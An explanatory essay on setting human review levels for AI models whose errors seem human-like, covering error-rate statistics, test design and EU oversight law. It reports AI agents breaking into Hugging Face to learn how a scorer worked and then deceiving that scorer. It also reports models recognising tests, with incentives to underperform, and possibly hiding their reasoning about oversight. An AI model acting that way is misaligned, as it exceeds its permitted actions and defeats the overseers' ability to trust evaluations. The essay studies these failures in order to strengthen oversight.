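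The planted objective is close to the one the contract firm has reason to fear, since both involve pleasing a rater instead of doing the work well. The exercise shows that a model can have such an objective and that skilled investigators can sometimes find it. It doesn't show how often ordinary training produces one, because the researchers planted it on purpose. It also doesn't refute the character account, because the model the secret team created was much like a cynical employee who exploits a bonus scheme.

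### Motives in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing on computer-security tasks took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had planted an objective in them. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report for the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, examined the agents' written reasoning. It concluded that they seemed to have attacked mainly because they wanted to understand how an automated scorer would mark the tasks, rather than to steal answers.

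The investigators had an AI model label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
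| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Understanding the scorer was the main motive for about 60 of them, and finding solutions or earlier attempts was the main motive for about 30. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check the labels in detail, and they warn that the two motives were often hard to separate. GPT-5.6 Sol, which assigned the labels, also ran about 5 per cent of the agents in the incident. Wijk and colleagues found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, so the motives it assigned may look more sympathetic than they should. As the arithmetic example shows, a model's stated reasoning may also not be what produced its behaviour.

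The agents' motive is familiar from students, who want to know how an exam will be marked. Some students want this most when they can't answer the questions, and many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete in the intended way. Several of the agents' other reasons are familiar too. They wrote about fairness to their peers, and some risked failing their own task to get information for the others.

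The agents' motive was familiar, but knowing it would not have helped anyone predict the attack. Students who want to know how an exam is marked usually ask the teacher or look up old papers, and hardly ever break into an outside company's computers. People who are tempted to go further generally hold back out of conscience or fear of being caught. The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. More than 90 per cent of those active at the time joined in. One agent reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

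One exception was an agent that refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Another agent vetoed a plan to email a stranger for access to data because it considered this social engineering, and the agent that had proposed the email obeyed. So the agents had scruples that a person would recognise, but it would be hard to predict when they would apply them.

Somebody who knew the agents' motive would also have needed to know what they believed. The agents already had a way to produce the answers their tasks required. They thought a scorer would read the record of their work and reject answers they had obtained improperly, so they went to great lengths to deceive it. OpenAI was not using such a scorer, and according to Wijk and colleagues, the agents could have had perfect scores by submitting the answers.

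The incident is strong evidence that models' failures can serve a steady aim, since hundreds of agents worked towards the same unintended end for days. This is consistent with Hägele and colleagues, who expected consistent failures where training had rewarded the wrong thing. The incident is weaker evidence on whether the agents had a human-like character or some other objective. Their talk of peers and sacrifice suggests a character, but one researcher pointed out that they had been trained to collaborate with other agents in some circumstances. Their aim of satisfying the scorer could equally have come directly from the training rewards. The investigators' remit did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

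OpenAI attributes the behaviour more to the training and the tasks than to anything like personality. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* reports that one internal model's elaborate cheating had worsened because cheating had worked in earlier training. The test had 989 tasks, including 198 that no model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* lists among its lessons that persistence is a valuable trait but can amplify misalignment.

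These explanations also came after the event, but they involve facts that somebody could have checked beforehand. The contract firm can likewise check whether misleading summaries earned good ratings during its own model's training, and whether some contracts contain terms so unwelcome that no accurate summary would satisfy the client.

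## Setting the level of review for a model that seems familiar

Suppose a partner at the firm proposes to check fewer of the contract model's summaries because the model "fails like a person". Whoever has to decide could go through six steps:

1. State which kind of likeness the partner means and what evidence supports it.
2. Name the decision that the likeness would change.
3. Check a random sample of the model's real outputs.
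4. Test the model outside the situations it normally meets.
5. Set the review rate by how much harm a fault could do before anyone noticed it.
6. Write down in advance what would restore full review.

### What the claim would change

Each of the three kinds of likeness would support a different change in how the firm reviews.

| What the model shares with people | What the firm could do | What the firm still wouldn't know |
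|---|---|---|
| The cases they fail on | Read the hard contracts first | How many errors the model makes, and how many of them reviewers would miss |
| Their wrong answers | Give reviewers a list of familiar slips to look for | Which summaries contain them |
| The causes of their errors | Use remedies that work on people, such as clearer templates | How the model behaves where those causes are absent |

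None of these is evidence that the model makes few errors. A firm that has measured how closely the model's errors resemble human ones may know which summaries to read first. Before it reads fewer summaries, though, it needs evidence that the unread ones are rarely wrong or that their errors are easy to correct. If the partner only means that the mistakes look familiar, nobody has measured the resemblance yet, and the firm could start by testing whether its reviewers can predict the model's failures.

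### What a clean random sample proves

The firm can estimate the model's error rate by picking finished summaries at random and checking each one against its contract. If it finds no errors, the true rate may still be above zero. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons of a simple formula for this situation, often called the rule of three. If an event has not occurred in n cases, and n is more than 30, then

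95 per cent upper bound on its rate = 3 / n

This follows from the earlier formula for the chance that n random cases contain no failures, (1 − p)^n, which is 5 per cent when the true failure rate p is about 3/n.

A random sample of 3,000 summaries without an error gives an upper bound on the model's error rate of about 0.1 per cent, or about 1,000 failures in a million uses. The true rate may well be lower, but if it were exactly 0.1 per cent, about one such sample in twenty would still contain no errors. A single error among the 3,000 would raise the bound to about 0.16 per cent.

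Many published safety tests are too small to support even this bound. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) reviews eight sets of prompts that researchers use to provoke harmful outputs. The largest has 2,100 prompts, so a model that passes all of them could still fail 0.14 per cent of the time. A model that fails on one prompt in 1,000 has a 73 per cent chance of passing all 313 prompts in another set, StrongREJECT.

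The bound also applies only to situations like those in the sample. A clean sample of English leases gives no bound for supply contracts in Japanese. Near-copies add little too, so 3,000 leases from 30 templates might provide little more evidence than 30 cases.

The rule also assumes that reviewers notice every error in the sample. If they catch only a share d of the errors, the bound becomes 3 / (n × d). The firm can estimate d by planting known errors in the sample. In the earlier example of 1,000 summaries, reviewers catch 50 per cent of the human-like model's errors and 80 per cent of the alien model's. At those rates, 3,000 apparently clean summaries give a bound of 0.2 per cent for the human-like model and 0.125 per cent for the alien one, so the same clean record is weaker evidence that the human-like model is reliable.

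Some failures are too rare to appear in any sample of practical size. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to forecast such failures by measuring how likely each test query was to produce the unwanted behaviour. The highest of these probabilities rose predictably with the number of queries, and the researchers used this trend to forecast failures across up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested.

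### Why hard cases are not enough

A firm that believes its model fails like a person will be tempted to test it only on contracts that people find hard. Suppose the model summarises contracts and invents a guarantor in 1 of every 500 plain leases but never in a difficult contract, and plain leases make up 90 per cent of the firm's work. A test on 1,000 difficult contracts would find no invented guarantors, even if the firm repeated it many times. A random sample of 1,000 contracts from the firm's work would have about a five in six chance of including at least one. Over 100,000 such contracts, about 180 clients would receive a summary with a false guarantor.

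In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI compared two kinds of sample for predicting how a new model's misbehaviour would change after release. The first was random conversations that users had held with an earlier model, with the new model writing the next reply. The second was prompts that OpenAI had selected because they had made models misbehave before. Among kinds of misbehaviour that became at least 1.5 times more or less common after release, the random conversations correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases, and the selected prompts in 7 of 13.

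The random conversations also contained a failure that OpenAI had not been tracking. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues found that an automated audit of these conversations would have revealed the failure before release.

Their forecasts of how often each failure would occur were weaker. GPT-5.4 misused its browser in this way 21 times as often as they had predicted. They attribute this mainly to differences between their simulation and the real system. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the method was no more accurate overall than assuming that rates would stay the same as in the previous model. They also point out that a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a sample of one million.

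### Choosing unfamiliar tests

A random sample covers the firm's current work, so the firm has to construct situations that the model has not yet encountered. A good start is to list what normally accompanies the intended goal and then change one of those things, as researchers did when they moved the coin in CoinRun. In the firm's work, an accurate summary usually goes with a satisfied client. The firm could test the model twice on the same contract, which contains a ruinous termination clause, and change only the covering note so that one client seems cautious and the other eager to sign.

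Such pairs can give a clear answer with few cases. Suppose the firm runs 100 pairs and the model treats the clause differently in 15 of them. In 13 of those, it plays down the clause only for the eager client, and in the other 2 only for the cautious one. If the client's mood made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1 per cent of the time.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) used a similar pair of tests in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a post on OpenAI's alignment research blog. In one version of a quiz, they told the model that scoring above a threshold would block its deployment, and in the other, that scoring below it would. During training, the model reasoned more and more about being tested, but only in the first version, where it had a reason to do badly on purpose. With only that version, the researchers could not have told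 whether the incentive or the quiz itself caused the increase.

The firm should also vary the stakes and the model's permissions. If the model handles invoices, the firm could present the same suspicious invoice for $50 and for $50,000, with and without permission to pay it, and with and without a person who approves each payment. It should run these tests in a copy of the system that cannot move real money. Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn that a model that behaves well only because it believes someone is monitoring it may behave badly when it believes nobody is.

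Finally, the firm can word the same request in several ways, since even GPT-5 did worse on reworded instructions. It should run each version several times to separate the effect of the wording from the model's variation between runs.

### When a model recognises the test

A model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported that the output of OpenAI's o3 sometimes included remarks that a task looked like an alignment test, and that this affected how often the model misbehaved. The share of its alignment-test attempts containing such remarks rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent during one stage of training, although the training in that stage included no alignment tests.

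Later work shows that many models can recognise tests when asked. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models records of tests and of real use and asked which was which. They scored each model by the chance that it rated a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each commercial developer scored highest in its family. A model that can recognise a test when asked does not necessarily think about whether it is being tested when no one asks, or act on it.

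Some standard tests are easy to recognise. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 classified 99 to 100 per cent of records from conventional tests as tests, compared with about 5 per cent of real conversations. The model relied mostly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py".

For a firm, the worst case is a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test. Suppose such a model passes 3,000 tests but recognised 90 per cent of them. Only the other 300 are evidence of how it behaves when it does not recognise a test, so the upper bound on its failure rate in that situation rises from 0.1 to 1 per cent. If it recognised 99 per cent, only 30 tests count, and the bound is about 10 per cent. The firm will not usually know what share the model recognised. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator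 that declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model too often mentioned being tested.

Whether a model recognises a test matters more for judging its objective than its ability. A model that can't follow a double negative will misread it either way, but a model that wants approval could report an unwelcome clause during a test and play it down for a real client. Recognising the test can also make results look worse than they should because, as Li and colleagues note, a model may misbehave when it realises that nothing in a simulation has real consequences.

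A model may detect that it is being tested without ever mentioning it. In one of their tests, Schoen and Nitishinskaya gave o3 a reason to falsify a log. Between the end of an earlier stage of training and release, the share of attempts in which o3 reasoned about oversight or rewards fell from 55 to 3 per cent, and the rate of misbehaviour fell from 95 to under 1 per cent. The researchers could not tell whether the model had become better behaved or had only stopped writing such reasoning down.

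Realistic tests reduce the problem. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 continue real conversations, it classified the resulting conversations as tests about as rarely as it did real ones. A firm could similarly give a new model last month's contracts with the clients' original instructions. It could also choose which live summaries to check only after the model has finished them, so that the model cannot detect which ones the firm will check.

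### Two deployments

Suppose the firm uses one model to draft letters and another to pay suppliers. Each makes human-like errors, handles 100,000 items a year, and made no errors in a check of 3,000 random items. A lawyer edits every letter before it goes out, so a mistake costs about $30 in extra editing. A wrong payment costs $20,000 on average, because the money often can't be recovered. As in the earlier example, an additional check costs $2 and catches 80 per cent of errors.

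| | Drafting assistant | Payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Errors a year at the upper bound of 0.1% | 100 | 100 |
| Cost of those errors without additional checks | $3,000 | $2 million |
| Cost of checking every item | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Error rate above which a check pays | 8.3% | 0.0125% |
| Clean random cases needed to show a lower rate | 36 | 24,000 |

The evidence is more than enough to stop the additional checks on every letter, but far too little to stop them on payments. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proposes a similar rule for software that reads financial documents. The software may process documents automatically only if the upper bound on the rate of each critical kind of error is below a limit set by the process owner. A firm that wants 95 per cent confidence in five such limits at once can require 99 per cent confidence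 in each. For a limit of 0.1 per cent, that takes about 4,600 cases without an error.

Even for letters, the firm needs some continuing review in case a new fault appears. If it checks a random share s of the outputs, and a check catches a share d of the faulty ones, then

average number of faulty outputs up to the first one caught = 1 / (s × d)

The number of faulty letters sent before the firm learns of a problem does not depend on how common the fault is, because a rarer fault takes longer to find but produces faulty letters more slowly. If the firm can accept about 25 such letters, a random check of 5 per cent is enough, although in one case in twenty more than about 73 would go out first. For payments, even one undetected error may be too many, and reviewers who check everything still miss one in five.

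Human-like failures can justify lighter review of the letters. If measurements show that the drafting assistant fails mostly on passages that people also find hard, lawyers can edit those passages closely and skim the rest. If this pattern does not hold for some new kind of letter, the random checks will probably reveal it, and the firm will have lost some editing time.

The same likeness gives little reassurance about payments. It was observed in a sample of ordinary invoices, and the largest losses may come from rare situations that the sample did not include. The likeness could even be a weakness, because fraudsters trick accounts clerks by sending convincing emails with new bank details for a real supplier. A payment agent that errs like a clerk might believe such an email, and so might the person who approves the payment.

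The firm therefore needs safeguards that work whatever causes the error, such as a limit on each payment, a list of approved accounts, a phone call to the supplier before any change of bank details, and a one-day delay in which somebody can cancel. Reviewers can then concentrate on large or unusual payments.

A payment agent is also harder to test realistically, because its actions depend on other systems. Williams and colleagues had a language model imitate the tools that a coding agent used, then asked a second model to compare real and simulated recordings in pairs and pick the real one. With a basic imitation, the second model wrongly picked the simulated recording 11.6 per cent of the time. When the imitation could also draw on the original recording, the code, past tool responses and read-only access to live services, this rose to 49.5 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from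 guessing. The results concern coding rather than payments, but they suggest that a firm would need a detailed copy of its accounts system to test a payment agent realistically.

The right level of review depends on whether the firm can undo an error in time, not on whether the model writes letters or pays bills. Letters that go to a court unedited would need closer review, and refundable payments of up to $20 could get less.

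### What would restore full review

A firm that cuts its checking should decide beforehand what would reverse the cut. After months without trouble, people can easily explain away a bad result, especially if the error looks like one they might have made. Williams and colleagues guarded against a similar temptation by fixing their main predictions for GPT-5.4 before they looked at the results. The firm could return to full review of the affected work if

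- the developer updates the model, or the firm changes its instructions;
- the model gets a new kind of work or new permissions;
- the random sample contains more errors than a set limit;
- reviewers catch fewer seeded errors than the firm assumed when it set the review rate;
- somebody finds an alien failure and nobody can explain it.

The limit on errors should allow for chance. Suppose the firm accepts an error rate of 1 per cent and checks 200 random summaries a month, so it expects about two errors. If it restores full review whenever it finds six or more, it will do so in fewer than 2 per cent of months while the error rate stays at 1 per cent, and in about four months out of five if the rate rises to 4 per cent. For payments, a single unexplained error should be enough to restore full review.

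### What EU law requires

According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight must be proportionate to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context of use. The Act classes many systems for recruitment and credit scoring as high-risk, but it probably wouldn't include a private firm's contract summariser.

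As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output and stop the system safely. For some systems that identify people from biometric data, two qualified people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as law enforcement and border control.

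Article 14 also names automation bias. It requires that the system be provided to users in a form that lets overseers stay aware that they may rely on it too much. But Vicente and Matute's warnings only partly fixed the problem, so a firm that wants to know whether its overseers catch errors still has to measure how often they do.

These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I, such as those for medical devices. Systems already on the market by those dates fall under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) notes that the Omnibus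 left the Act's general application date unchanged, so other parts already apply.

Practical guidance is still developing. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, has published a *Human oversight guideline* on Article 14, and the amended Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15. Article 14 does not specify what share of outputs to check or what error rate is acceptable, and it makes no allowance for systems whose mistakes resemble human ones.
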